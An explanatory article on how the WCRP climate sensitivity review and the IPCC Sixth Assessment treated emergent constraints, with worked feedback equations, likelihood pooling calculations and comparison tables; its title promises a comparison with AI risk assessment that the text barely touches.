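# How the IPCC Sixth Assessment and the WCRP Sensitivity Review Weighed Emergent Constraints, and Whether AI Risk Assessment Should Do the Same

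## What is climate sensitivity, and what is an emergent constraint?

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth warms when the carbon dioxide in its atmosphere doubles. Nobody can measure it directly, because the full response takes centuries, so scientists infer it from the physics of clouds and water vapour, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the ice ages and warm periods of the distant past. Emergent constraints are another way to estimate it. Researchers look for an observable quantity that rises or falls with sensitivity across a set of climate models, then use a real measurement of that quantity to judge which sensitivities are plausible.

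How much weight such estimates deserve is disputed, and two large assessments treated them differently. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020), a review by 25 scientists working under the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), left emergent constraints out of its main calculation. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), counted them as evidence. The chapter builds on the review, and four of its twelve lead authors (Piers Forster, Kyle Armour, Thorsten Mauritsen and Masahiro Watanabe) and two of its contributing authors also helped write the review.

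Forecasts of AI capability raise a similar problem, since many of them also extend a fitted line beyond what people can currently observe.

### Forcing, feedback and one equation

Sunlight brings energy into the climate system and infrared radiation carries it out. Extra carbon dioxide holds back some of the infrared radiation, so for a while more energy arrives than leaves. The initial imbalance is called the forcing, ΔF, and is measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). Forster and colleagues estimate that doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.93 ± 0.47 W/m².

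The surface then warms, and a warmer planet sends more energy to space. The feedback parameter, λ, is the change in net energy flow into the Earth per degree of warming. (The IPCC writes it α.) The two quantities fit into a simple budget:

ΔN = ΔF + λΔT

Here ΔT is the warming so far and ΔN is the imbalance that remains. In a stable climate λ is negative, so each degree of warming cancels part of the forcing. Warming stops when ΔN reaches zero. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, that gives the sensitivity:

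S = −ΔF/λ

If the forcing is 4.0 W/m² and λ is −1.30 W/m² per degree, S is 4.0 divided by 1.30, or about 3.1 degrees.

λ is itself a sum. Sherwood and colleagues split it into six parts. The strongest is the Planck feedback, the plain fact that a hotter body radiates more, and it is negative. The other five come from water vapour (together with the way temperature falls with height), clouds, the reflectivity of snow and ice, the stratosphere, and the chemical make-up of the air. Some of these amplify warming, which pushes the sum towards zero. Water vapour adds the most warming, according to Forster and colleagues, and clouds add the most uncertainty.

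Because λ sits in the denominator, equal steps in λ do not give equal steps in S. With the forcing held at 4.0 W/m²:

| λ (W/m² per degree) | S (degrees) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 2.0 | |
| −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| −1.2 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| −0.8 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| −0.4 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

The slope of the curve is S²/ΔF, so a small error in λ changes the sensitivity estimate four times as much at 4 degrees as at 2. In the IPCC report, Forster and colleagues use the physics of the separate feedbacks to assess λ at −1.16, with a symmetric range of −1.81 to −0.51. Dividing 3.93 by the magnitudes of these values gives a central estimate of 3.4 degrees and a range of 2.2 to 7.7. This is why scientists found low sensitivities easier to exclude than high ones, and why extra evidence against high values is so attractive.

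### ECS, S and TCR

Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the long-term warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, once the energy imbalance averages zero over several centuries. By convention, it excludes the slow response of the ice sheets. Computing it in a full climate model requires simulating more than a thousand years, and few groups have the computing resources to do that.

The WCRP review used effective sensitivity, or S, which takes less computing to estimate than equilibrium sensitivity. Modellers instantly quadruple carbon dioxide in a simulation and run it for 150 years. They plot each year's energy imbalance against that year's warming, fit a straight line, and extend it to the point where the imbalance would be zero. S is half the warming at that point, because a quadrupling is two doublings and S is the warming from one.

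The straight line assumes that λ stays constant after year 150, but in most models it changes. One reason is the pattern effect: feedbacks depend on where the surface warms, and the pattern of warming keeps shifting for centuries. In the long simulations that Sherwood and colleagues examined, the median final warming per doubling after a quadrupling was 17% above S. Two doublings warm the planet somewhat more than twice as much as one, which offsets much of the gap. For a single doubling, ECS exceeded S by only 6% on average. The reviewers put an uncertainty of ±20% on that figure and warned that ECS could be well above S but is very unlikely to be well below it. The two can still be treated as interchangeable for most purposes.

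The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming at the time carbon dioxide doubles after rising by 1% a year, which takes 70 years. TCR is lower than ECS because the deep ocean is still absorbing heat at that point. The IPCC's best estimates are 1.8 degrees for TCR and 3 degrees for ECS. TCR depends on how fast the ocean takes up heat as well as on λ, and across models it correlates less closely with S than ECS does (0.81 against 0.94). But the warming observed so far may constrain TCR better than it constrains S. The same observable can therefore be much stronger evidence about one quantity than about the other.

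### The range that would not narrow

In July 1979 nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. The White House science office had asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent judgement on carbon dioxide and climate. The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), the group's report, gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees for climate sensitivity, but no probability that the true value lay within it.

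Thirty-four years later, the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report gave the same range, 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, and called it "likely", which the IPCC defines as a probability of at least 66%. This left up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lay outside the range. "Very likely" means at least 90%, and a very likely range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The Sixth Assessment gave ECS a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees and a very likely range of 2 to 5 degrees.

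The IPCC sometimes gives only an upper or a lower limit. A limit it calls "extremely likely", meaning a probability above 95%, corresponds to one end of a very likely range. The IPCC also grades its confidence in a finding separately from the finding's probability. Forster and colleagues have high confidence in most of the bounds on ECS but only medium confidence in the 5-degree upper end.

Sherwood and colleagues cite an estimate that halving the uncertainty in climate sensitivity would save ten trillion US dollars on average, if governments responded to the information in the best possible way. That assumption is idealized, but the estimate helps explain why researchers looked for shortcuts to a narrower range.

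### The recipe for an emergent constraint

Emergent constraints rely on differences between climate models. A model divides the atmosphere into boxes far larger than a cloud, so it has to represent clouds with approximate formulas, and several defensible formulas exist. Modelling groups around the world have made different choices and built a few dozen models. A set of these models run under the same instructions is called a model ensemble. The best-known ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in rounds that include CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6. In recent models, equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) ranges from about 1.5 to 6 degrees (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2021, *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*).

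Weather forecasters deal with differences of this kind by keeping score. Hurricanes come every year, forecasters compare each prediction with what happened, and over time they drop the formulas that do badly. Climate scientists cannot do this for the response to doubled carbon dioxide, since there is one Earth and the outcome lies in the future. The emergent constraint is a way round the missing scorecard:

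1. Run the ensemble, and record the sensitivity of each model. Call it Y.
2. Choose something that instruments can observe today, and record its value in each model. Call it X.
3. Plot Y against X, one point per model, and fit a line.
4. Measure X in the real world, with its error.
5. Read off the value of Y at that point on the line, and widen the answer for the measurement error and for the scatter of the models.

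The relationship is "emergent" because it appears only across the ensemble of models. Williamson and colleagues write it as Y = f(X) + ε, where f is the fitted relationship and ε is a model's departure from it. The method works only if the models' values of X vary widely compared with the measurement error, ε is small, and the ensemble is reasonably large.

Hall and Qu published the first well-established emergent constraint, which concerns snow, in 2006. Snow reflects sunlight, so when warming melts it, the darker ground absorbs more heat and melts more snow. Models differ almost threefold in the strength of this feedback under climate change. Snow also retreats every spring, and satellites can measure that retreat. Models with a stronger feedback in spring also have a stronger feedback under climate change. This relationship is nearly linear and appears in CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6.

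Snow is a favourable case because the observable and the target involve the same physical process, one over a season and the other over a century, so it makes sense that one should predict the other. Global sensitivity combines every feedback, and an observable that reflects one of them may have little to do with the rest. Its correlation with the total needs further explanation, or it may be due to chance.

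### A worked example with six invented models

Suppose X is the percentage by which low cloud over the subtropical ocean shrinks when the sea surface is one degree warmer than usual. Six imaginary models give these values:

| Model | X (% per degree) | Sensitivity Y (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| C | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| D | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| E | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| F | 3.5 | 4.4 |

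Without any observation, the best estimate of the sensitivity is the average, 3.25 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 1.0. The fitted line is Y = 1.0 + 1.0 × X, and the correlation is 0.95. A satellite then measures the real value of X as 2.6, with a standard error of 0.3. At that value, the line gives a sensitivity of 3.6 degrees.

The error in the estimate has three sources. The measurement error of 0.3, multiplied by the slope of 1.0, contributes 0.3 degrees. The models' scatter about the line contributes 0.36 degrees. Uncertainty in the line's height, which comes from fitting it to only six points, contributes 0.16 degrees. The square root of the sum of the squares of these three errors is 0.5 degrees, so the estimate is 3.6 ± 0.5 degrees, half the width of the original spread. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 66% range is 3.1 to 4.1 degrees and the 90% range is 2.8 to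 4.4 degrees.

It looks like a large gain from one satellite measurement. But a seventh group might then publish a model with an X of 1.5 and a sensitivity of 4.5 degrees, perhaps because its Southern Ocean clouds behave in a way that X does not reflect. The correlation would drop from 0.95 to 0.65, even though nothing about the real Earth had changed. The estimate would move only slightly, to 3.8 degrees, but its error would nearly double to 0.95 degrees, about as wide as the spread of the models without any observation.

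The error bar also leaves out any error that all the models share, because its three terms come only from the measurement and from differences between the models. If every model lacks the same process, the points can lie close to a line that the real climate does not follow. Williamson and colleagues list this among the dangers of the method, along with code sharing between modelling groups, which means that an ensemble of six models provides fewer than six independent estimates. They also warn against searching model output for correlations, because a search over enough observables will find a strong one by chance.

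### Likelihood functions, and what happens when they multiply

To combine an estimate like this with other evidence, both assessments had to express the evidence in a common form. The WCRP review used the likelihood function, a curve that gives the probability of the evidence at each possible value of the unknown quantity. For the six-model example, the curve is a bell with its peak at 3.6 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The observation would be about 14% as probable with a sensitivity of 4.6 degrees, two standard deviations above the peak, as with a sensitivity of 3.6.

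Bayes's rule turns a likelihood into a probability for the sensitivity itself by multiplying it by a prior, which is the probability assigned before seeing the evidence. Sherwood and colleagues illustrate the difference between a likelihood and a probability with a medical test that is right 95% of the time, for a disease that 1% of the people tested have. A patient who tests positive has only about a 16% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people that the false positives outnumber the true ones.

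When two pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihoods multiply, and the product is narrower than either. The reviewers give the example of a thermometer with an error of 2 degrees. Combining two readings of the same water from instruments that work on different principles reduces the error to 1.4 degrees. Taking a second reading with the same thermometer doesn't help, because both readings have the same error. If the two thermometers come from one manufacturer, the improvement depends on what causes their errors, which someone has to investigate.

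The WCRP review multiplies three likelihoods in this way, one each for process evidence, the historical record and the climates of the distant past. Its main calculation assumes that they are independent. An emergent constraint could be included as a fourth likelihood. For example, combining the six-model estimate of 3.6 ± 0.5 with a fully independent estimate of 3.0 ± 0.5 would give 3.3 ± 0.35.

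However, two emergent constraints from one ensemble are much like two thermometers from one manufacturer, because they use the same models and often depend on the same clouds. The WCRP review compiled seventeen published constraints. Multiplying seventeen curves as wide as the one above would shrink the error from 0.5 degrees to 0.12, which is several times smaller than either assessment's error for all of its evidence combined.

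## How did the WCRP review handle emergent constraints?

Sherwood and colleagues pooled the seventeen constraints into a single likelihood curve instead of multiplying them together. They left this curve out of their main calculation and used it only in a side calculation, where it barely changes the answer. This is mostly because the curve is wide, and they chose its width by judgement.

### Seventeen constraints, one method

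The seventeen constraints come from fourteen papers published between 2000 and 2018, which report their results in different forms. Volodin (2008) gave a sensitivity of 3.6 ± 0.3 degrees. Siler and colleagues (2017) gave 3.68 ± 1.30, where the error is a 90% range. Others reported only that the models closest to the observations tended to have high sensitivities, and two made no specific statement about sensitivity.

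The reviewers therefore applied the same procedure to every constraint. They fitted a straight line across the CMIP3 and CMIP5 models together and read off the sensitivity at the observed value. The data came from *Evaluating Emergent Constraints for Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* (Caldwell et al., 2018), which examined nineteen published constraints. The reviewers also ran a second set of fits with the feedback parameter λ in place of sensitivity.

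| What the observable describes | Number of constraints | Central estimates of S (degrees) | Central estimates of λ (W/m² per degree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cloud | 4 | 3.06 to 4.13 | −1.20 to −0.82 |
| Cloud in general | 2 | 3.55 and 3.63 | −0.97 for both |
| Humidity | 6 | 3.26 to 4.13 | −1.14 to −0.76 |
| Rainfall | 1 | 4.02 | −0.87 |
| Radiation | 1 | 3.53 | −1.05 |
| Temperature | 2 | 2.91 and 3.23 | −1.22 and −1.16 |
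| Circulation | 1 | 2.80 | −1.23 |

All the estimates of S fall between 2.8 and 4.2 degrees. They average 3.60, with a standard deviation of 0.42.

One of the low-cloud constraints, from Zhai and colleagues (2015), closely resembles the invented observable in the six-model example. It measures how the amount of low cloud changes with sea surface temperature from season to season, over oceans between 20 and 40 degrees of latitude where the air is sinking. Low clouds adjust to the water below and the air above within hours or days, so they may well respond to a warm season much as they would to a warmer century. The refitted estimate is 4.13 degrees.

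Three of the humidity constraints come from a 2014 paper on which Sherwood was also the first author. They concern how strongly air mixes between the boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, and the layer above it. One measures the mixing that a model's grid is fine enough to resolve (4.13 degrees), another measures mixing at smaller scales (3.26), and the third is the sum of the two (4.07). The paper itself used the sum to estimate a most likely sensitivity of about 4 degrees and a lower limit of about 3.

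The circulation constraint, from Lipat and colleagues (2017), gives the lowest estimate in the set. It uses the latitude of the southern edge of the Hadley cell in the southern summer. The Hadley cell is the loop of air that rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. For this constraint, the models closest to the observations have lower sensitivities. However, the edge of the Hadley cell is only indirectly connected to the global energy budget, so explaining its link to sensitivity takes more steps than explaining the link for a cloud measurement.

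Cox and colleagues (2018) started from theory. If λ is close to zero, little pulls the planet's temperature back after a random disturbance, so it should wander further from its average and take longer to return. They combined the size and persistence of the year-to-year variations to estimate a sensitivity of 2.8 degrees, with a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4. The refitted central estimate is 2.91.

These are fewer than seventeen separate pieces of evidence. One is the sum of two others, and Caldwell and colleagues showed that several more are closely related. Many depend on tropical low clouds, whose reflection of sunlight accounts for much of the difference in sensitivity between models.

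### Why the reviewers changed from S to λ

The reviewers pooled the estimates of λ and left out the estimates of S. They chose λ because a record of today's clouds or humidity helps estimate the feedbacks but contains no direct information about the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, which sensitivity also depends on.

Another advantage of fitting a line to λ instead of S is that it leaves the models' relationship between λ and forcing out of the estimate. In many models, a λ closer to zero goes with a weaker forcing, which narrows the spread of sensitivities in CMIP5 by about 0.6 degrees. Sherwood and colleagues point out that nobody fully understands this relationship and that it looks weaker in CMIP6.

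Fitting λ instead of S raised the pooled estimate of sensitivity by more than a third of a degree, before anyone had decided how much weight the estimate should have. The seventeen estimates of λ average −1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.14. With the review's forcing of 4.0 W/m², that average gives a sensitivity of nearly 4.0 degrees, well above the 3.60 from fitting S directly. The two averages agree only if the forcing is about 3.6 W/m².

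The average is stable, moving by no more than 0.05 when the reviewers dropped the constraints that had failed the tests of Caldwell and colleagues. They adopted −1.01 as the centre of a bell-shaped likelihood for λ, but still had to choose its width.

### A width of 0.6 instead of 0.14

The figure of 0.14 measures how closely the seventeen central estimates agree. It would be a poor error bar for the group because the estimates all come from the same models. The reviewers also thought that adding up the errors in the fitted lines and the observations was not enough. Those errors describe the scatter among existing models and give little information about values of λ that no existing model has.

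The WCRP review used a wider curve partly because researchers are free to choose the region, season and height in the atmosphere that define an observable. One of the humidity constraints, for instance, uses a dry zone between 8.5 and 20 degrees south. There is no evidence that anyone adjusted those boundaries to improve a correlation. But researchers who try several definitions may settle, perhaps without noticing, on the one that works best in the models they have, and the resulting relationship will then look more reliable than it is.

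The method also assumes that everything else relevant to λ is complete and unbiased in the models, which Sherwood and colleagues give reasons to doubt elsewhere in the review. They do not trust the models to simulate the area of anvil clouds, the broad sheets of high cloud that spread out from tropical storms. In the models, this area has only a small effect on the energy budget as the planet warms. From satellite observations, the reviewers put the feedback at −0.20 ± 0.20 W/m² per degree, which would restrain warming. If that is right, a constraint could use a perfect measurement of low cloud and still give too high a sensitivity, because the models behind it lack the cooling effect of anvil clouds. The reviewers also found that many models err in the opposite direction by making high-latitude clouds brighten too much as they warm, which restrains warming more than it should. All such errors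 affect an emergent constraint, and nobody knows how large their net effect is.

The remaining reason was that the physical explanations are mostly unverified. Each paper offers one, but most of the observables relate to only a few of the feedbacks that make up λ. One possible check is whether the observable correlates, across models, with the specific feedback given in the explanation, but for many constraints the explanation is too vague to identify one.

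These arguments justify a curve wider than 0.14, but they don't determine how wide. The reviewers chose 0.6 W/m² per degree, which they noted was about 40% larger than the 0.44 error they had assigned to their process evidence, which adds up the separate feedbacks. They chose the larger figure because they considered emergent constraints less rigorous than process evidence and thought the constraints should therefore be treated as less precise. They did not calculate it from the constraints.

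This discount is severe by the standards of the original papers. With a forcing of 4.0 W/m², the range from Siler and colleagues corresponds to an error in λ of about 0.27, and the range from Cox and colleagues to about 0.34. The reviewers gave all seventeen constraints together an error roughly twice as large as either team had claimed for a single one. Williamson and Sansom (2019) argue in *How Are Emergent Constraints Quantifying Uncertainty and What Do They Leave Behind?* that the usual statistical assumptions behind emergent constraints are strong, hard to defend, and lead researchers to understate the uncertainty. Their argument supports using a larger error, though not necessarily one this large.

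The effect of the width is easiest to see by converting the curve for λ back into sensitivities. The table gives the likelihood at each sensitivity relative to its peak, again with a forcing of 4.0:

| Sensitivity (degrees) | Relative likelihood, width 0.6 | Relative likelihood, width 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.60 | below 0.001 |

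The narrower curve would be strong evidence against a sensitivity of 3 degrees, which is close to the best estimate in both assessments. The wider curve is still evidence against 2 degrees, but it hardly distinguishes 3 degrees from 6, and better evidence would be most useful at high sensitivities.

### Three reasons for leaving the curve out

Sherwood and colleagues widened the likelihood curve but still left it out of their main calculation. They explained that many of the constraints were unconfirmed, that they doubted the constraints were independent of the process evidence, and that the curve was ad hoc.

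By confirmation they meant a verified physical mechanism and a correlation that holds in a different set of models. The record on the second was already poor. Of five constraints that researchers had built on earlier ensembles, Caldwell and colleagues found that four had no skill at predicting sensitivity in CMIP5. Tests on CMIP6 were still to come. Even some constraints that Caldwell and colleagues considered credible were only weakly correlated with sensitivity. In a blog post, Lewis (2018), an independent researcher who publishes on climate sensitivity, reproduces the CMIP5 correlations for all four of these. The correlation is 0.40 for the resolved mixing from the 2014 humidity paper and 0.38 for a measure of how shallow tropical low clouds are. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation between models.

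The reviewers thought that every emergent constraint, even an unconfirmed one, carries at least a little information about sensitivity. So they gave all seventeen equal weight in the pooled average, including those that failed.

Independence is the more serious difficulty, because the likelihoods can be multiplied only if the lines of evidence are independent. The process evidence and the emergent constraints both use climate models, and in places they use the same observations. The reviewers' estimate of the feedback from tropical low clouds draws on satellite analyses that include Zhai and colleagues (2015) and Brient and Schneider (2016), and both papers also supply constraints to the list of seventeen. Adding the pooled curve to the main calculation would count part of the evidence from these two papers twice.

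There are also reasons to treat the two methods as independent. They work very differently, and some constraints use observables that play no part in the process evidence. All seventeen constraints also put λ closer to zero than the process estimate of −1.30, which would be odd if they only duplicated that evidence. But a missing process could produce the same pattern by biasing either method. Anvil clouds are an obvious candidate, since their estimated feedback of −0.20 would cover about two-thirds of the gap between −1.30 and −1.01. The reviewers concluded that the two methods are partly dependent, but they could not say how dependent, which they would need to know to multiply the two lines of evidence together.

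The third reason was that the reviewers had improvised the likelihood. No established method existed for combining constraints that might depend on each other, and Bretherton and Caldwell had only just made a first attempt in 2020. Taken alone, this is a weak reason for exclusion, because the main calculation also relies on judgement. For the tropical low-cloud feedback, the reviewers raised the error from 0.11 to 0.16 and described the choice as subjective. But there they were enlarging an error that a published analysis had derived, and detailed simulations of individual clouds agreed with the satellite results. For the pooled constraints, they had to supply almost all of the likelihood's width themselves.

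### What happened when they put it back

In the sensitivity test, the reviewers multiplied the pooled curve into the main calculation as though it were fully independent, to see the largest effect it could have.

| | Main calculation | With emergent constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Median S (degrees) | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 66% range | 2.6–3.9 | 2.7–4.0 |
| 5–95% range | 2.3–4.7 | 2.4–4.8 |

Every figure rose by 0.1 degrees, and neither range narrowed. When the reviewers instead used a prior that made all sensitivities equally probable, the median rose to 3.5 degrees and the top of the 5–95% range to 5.7. Leaving out the historical evidence, the cold palaeoclimate evidence or the warm palaeoclimate evidence moved one end of that range by 0.3 or 0.4 degrees and the other by no more than 0.1.

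Sherwood and colleagues explain the small effect by their low confidence in the constraints and by the constraints not disagreeing much with the other evidence. The first explanation is partly circular, because they represented their low confidence as a width of 0.6 in the calculation, which helped make the effect small. Assuming independence gives the constraints their largest influence, but only at that width.

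A rough calculation shows how much the width matters. The reviewers' own calculation handles several uncertain quantities at once, but this one fixes the forcing at exactly 4.0 W/m² and treats the main result as a bell curve in λ. The published values of 2.3, 3.1 and 4.7 degrees then correspond to λ of −1.74, −1.29 and −0.85, or about −1.29 ± 0.27.

To combine two independent bell curves, weight each centre by one over the square of its width. The main result has a weight of 1/0.27², or 13.7. At a width of 0.6 the constraints have a weight of 2.8, so the combined centre is

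λ = (13.7 × −1.29 + 2.8 × −1.01) / (13.7 + 2.8) = −1.24

and the median sensitivity is 4.0/1.24, or 3.2 degrees. The combined width is one over the square root of the total weight, 0.25, which gives a 5–95% range of 2.4 to 4.8. The approximation reproduces the reviewers' published figures for the test to one decimal place, so it is good enough for trying other widths.

With a standard deviation of 0.14, the constraints' weight rises from 2.8 to 51. The centre of the combined estimate moves to −1.07, and the median sensitivity moves to 3.7 degrees.

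| Width given to the constraints | Their share of the weight | Median S (degrees) | 5–95% range | Probability that S is below 3 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0% | 3.1 | 2.3–4.7 | 44% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 3.2 | 2.4–4.8 | 36% |
| 0.27 | 50% | 3.5 | 2.7–4.8 | 17% |
| 0.14 | 79% | 3.7 | 3.1–4.6 | 2% |

The chosen width therefore decided how much the evidence counted. A width of 0.14 is indefensible for the reasons already given, but 0.27 is harder to dismiss. It treats all seventeen constraints together as no more informative than Siler and colleagues claimed their single constraint to be, and it still raises the median by 0.4 degrees. A reader who accepts 0.6 has to believe that the published error bars are much too small, or that the constraints share an error that their agreement cannot reveal. Both beliefs are reasonable given the failures in CMIP5 and the constraints' shared reliance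 on one family of models, but neither leads to 0.6 in particular.

The top of the range hardly moves in any row, because a narrower curve shifts the centre towards higher sensitivities but also trims the upper tail, and the two effects nearly cancel. The bottom of the range rises from 2.3 to 3.1 degrees. In this case, caution about emergent constraints mainly kept lower sensitivities within the range and had little effect on the estimate of the worst case.

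Sherwood and colleagues remark that their main result resembles what the constraints suggest in aggregate, but this is only partly reassuring. The ranges overlap, and the main result lies well within the pooled curve at its chosen width. However, the reviewers also read the constraints as evidence for a sensitivity above 2.8 degrees, and in the approximation above, the main result leaves a probability of about 30% that the true value is lower.

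### Where emergent constraints still counted

The exclusion applied to constraints on total sensitivity. Sherwood and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning for single feedbacks, such as the one from high-latitude clouds. As these clouds warm, ice gives way to liquid droplets, which reflect more sunlight. Across models, how their brightness responds to temperature in the present climate corresponds closely to how it responds to long-term warming, so present-day observations should be a guide to the feedback. Two satellite analyses, scaled to the whole globe, gave −0.06 and +0.07 W/m² per degree. The reviewers set the feedback at 0.0 ± 0.10 and included it in the main calculation. The objection about indirectness is much weaker here, as it is for Hall and Qu's snow constraint.

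Emergent constraints on total sensitivity also lend some support to the reviewers' verbal argument against low values, though they contribute nothing to the numerical estimate. A sensitivity of 1.5 degrees or less would probably require low clouds to restrain warming. For that to be true, the reviewers write, the emergent constraints, the satellite evidence and the detailed cloud simulations would all have to be wrong.

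The seventeen constraints all use features of the present-day climate. The reviewers considered constraints from past temperature changes separately, alongside the historical and palaeoclimate evidence, and did not use those constraints to narrow the main result either.

The most promising emergent constraint uses the warming since the 1970s. Models with a high sensitivity tend to warm more over this period, and the global average cooling effect of aerosols, small particles from burning fuel and other sources, seems to have changed little. The reviewers accepted that this constraint could narrow the range of the transient climate response (TCR) relatively well. They were more doubtful about S, because the pattern effect may have held back recent warming by an amount that the constraint does not allow for, and because the method assumes that the models are right about the small change in aerosol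 cooling. For the historical evidence, they instead used an energy budget, estimating warming, forcing and heat uptake separately.

For the Last Glacial Maximum, about 20,000 years ago, the correlation between models' cooling and their sensitivity was weak, because models also differ in how they respond to the ice sheets, which have no counterpart in future warming. The models' sensitivities, from about 2 to 5 degrees, were also all reasonably compatible with the ice-age evidence, so that evidence did little to distinguish between them. A similar constraint from the warm mid-Pliocene, about three million years ago, gave a sensitivity consistent with the review's other results. But the reviewers considered it too fragile to narrow their range, because both the temperatures of the time and the conditions that modellers must feed into their simulations are so uncertain.

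## How did the IPCC Sixth Assessment handle them?

A year after the WCRP review, the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Report* (2021) made emergent constraints a separate line of evidence. The chapter by Forster and colleagues used them to estimate equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), along with process evidence, the instrumental record of warming and past climates. But it accepted only seven studies of emergent constraints as evidence on ECS, and those studies included none of the seventeen constraints that Sherwood and colleagues had pooled.

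### Global temperature counted, clouds did not

Forster and colleagues sorted the published constraints by the kind of observation they use. Some use a change in global or near-global temperature, or in the planet's energy budget, such as the cooling in the last ice age or the warming since the 1970s. The rest use a particular process or a feature of the present climate, most often low cloud over the tropical ocean. The IPCC used only the first group to estimate ECS.

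The IPCC argued that ECS is itself a change in global temperature and depends on the sum of all the feedbacks. Like the WCRP reviewers, it was concerned that models may lack the cooling effect of anvil clouds. Recorded warming already includes any such effect, so a constraint based on global warming at least partly accounts for it, while one based on low cloud does not. The IPCC therefore treats a low-cloud constraint as evidence about the low-cloud feedback only. That evidence agrees with the process evidence that these clouds amplify warming.

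This decision lowered the estimate considerably. The studies of tropical low cloud have medians of 3.5 to 4 degrees, and many of them give a low probability to anything below 3. Constraints that use regional or seasonal patterns of temperature and radiation have best estimates of 3.3 to 3.7 degrees. The IPCC considered these unreliable, because it is unclear how a model's errors in today's climate bear on the sum of its long-term feedbacks. The seven studies that remained give lower values:

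| What the study observes | Models | Best estimate of ECS (degrees) | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo | CMIP3 | 2.4 | 1.7–4.1 |
| Short-term variations in the energy budget | CMIP5 | 3.3 | 2.4–4.5 |
| Tropical sea temperatures in the last ice age | Ice-age ensemble | 2.5 | 1.3–4.2 |
| Tropical sea temperatures in the mid-Pliocene | Pliocene ensemble | none given | 1.9–3.7 |
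| Ice age and Pliocene combined | Five past-climate ensembles | 2.5 | 0.8–4.0 |
| Global warming, 1970–2005 | CMIP5 | 2.8 | 1.7–4.1 |
| Global warming, 1975–2019 | CMIP6 | 2.6 | 1.5–4.0 |

The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, except for the energy-budget study, which gives a 66% range. (The chapter is inconsistent about the Pinatubo range, which its table lists as 5–95% but its text labels "likely".) The six best estimates average 2.7 degrees.

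Global constraints have weaknesses too, and several of these weaknesses probably push the estimate down. The IPCC judged it more likely than not that natural variability makes the estimates from post-1970s warming too low. It also cited evidence that periods with large volcanic eruptions lead to underestimates, because of the pattern effect. The ice-age constraint depends on few models and did not hold up when Hopcroft and Valdes (2015) repeated it with a different ensemble. Even the energy-budget study has to assume that the models are right about snow and ice feedbacks, because it uses month-to-month variations and snow and ice are unlikely to respond that quickly.

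### Almost the opposite of the WCRP selection

The WCRP review had pooled the present-climate constraints but not those from recent warming and past climates, so the two selections are nearly opposite. But both assessments used observations of particular clouds as process evidence on single feedbacks. The IPCC also left out the constraint from Cox and colleagues, which the WCRP review had pooled, although that constraint uses global temperature. Its result depends on disputed choices of method.

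The two teams differed on this even though they had several authors in common. A constraint from the present climate uses little of the historical and palaeoclimate data behind the WCRP review's other lines of evidence, so it is more likely to add new information. A constraint from global warming is more directly related to climate sensitivity, but it reuses a temperature record that another line of evidence already uses. Forster and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but argue that combining dependent lines still narrows the range, and that the result will lie closest to the line with the narrowest range.

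The choice between the two sets matters a great deal, because the WCRP review's pooled curve peaks near 4.0 degrees, while the IPCC's seven studies centre on about 2.7. The review treats its constraints as evidence for a sensitivity above 2.8 degrees, but four of the IPCC's six best estimates are below that value.

### Why the IPCC did not multiply the studies

The global constraints draw on very different observations, such as a volcanic eruption, an ice age and fifty years of warming. The IPCC accepted that several of them are nearly independent and that combining them could therefore look like very strong evidence.

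Four of the estimates use separate observations: Pinatubo, the energy budget, the combined ice-age and Pliocene estimate, and the warming from 1970 to 2005. A rough way to combine them is to treat each as a bell curve as wide as its published range and multiply the curves as if they were independent. This gives an ECS of 2.7 degrees, with a 5–95% range of 2.0 to 3.4 and about one chance in a thousand that ECS exceeds 4 degrees.

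Forster and colleagues declined to do this because many of the studies reuse the same models. They also considered the method too immature, because researchers may not have accounted for its systematic biases. Their comments on the pattern effect provide an example. If it lowers both the Pinatubo estimate and the estimate from recent warming, the two will agree because they share an error, and multiplying them would wrongly treat that agreement as confirmation.

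Instead the IPCC "conservatively added" uncertainty and assessed that emergent constraints make ECS very likely 1.5 to 5.0 degrees, with medium confidence. It gave no formula for the widening. Most of the single studies have lower limits near 1.5 degrees and several have upper limits near 4, so nearly all the widening is at the upper end. The IPCC supports the 5-degree limit by noting that no study, including those it set aside, has a very likely upper limit above it. This slightly overstates the support, because the energy-budget study's 66% range reaches 4.5 degrees, and a bell curve of that width would have its 95th percentile somewhat above 5.

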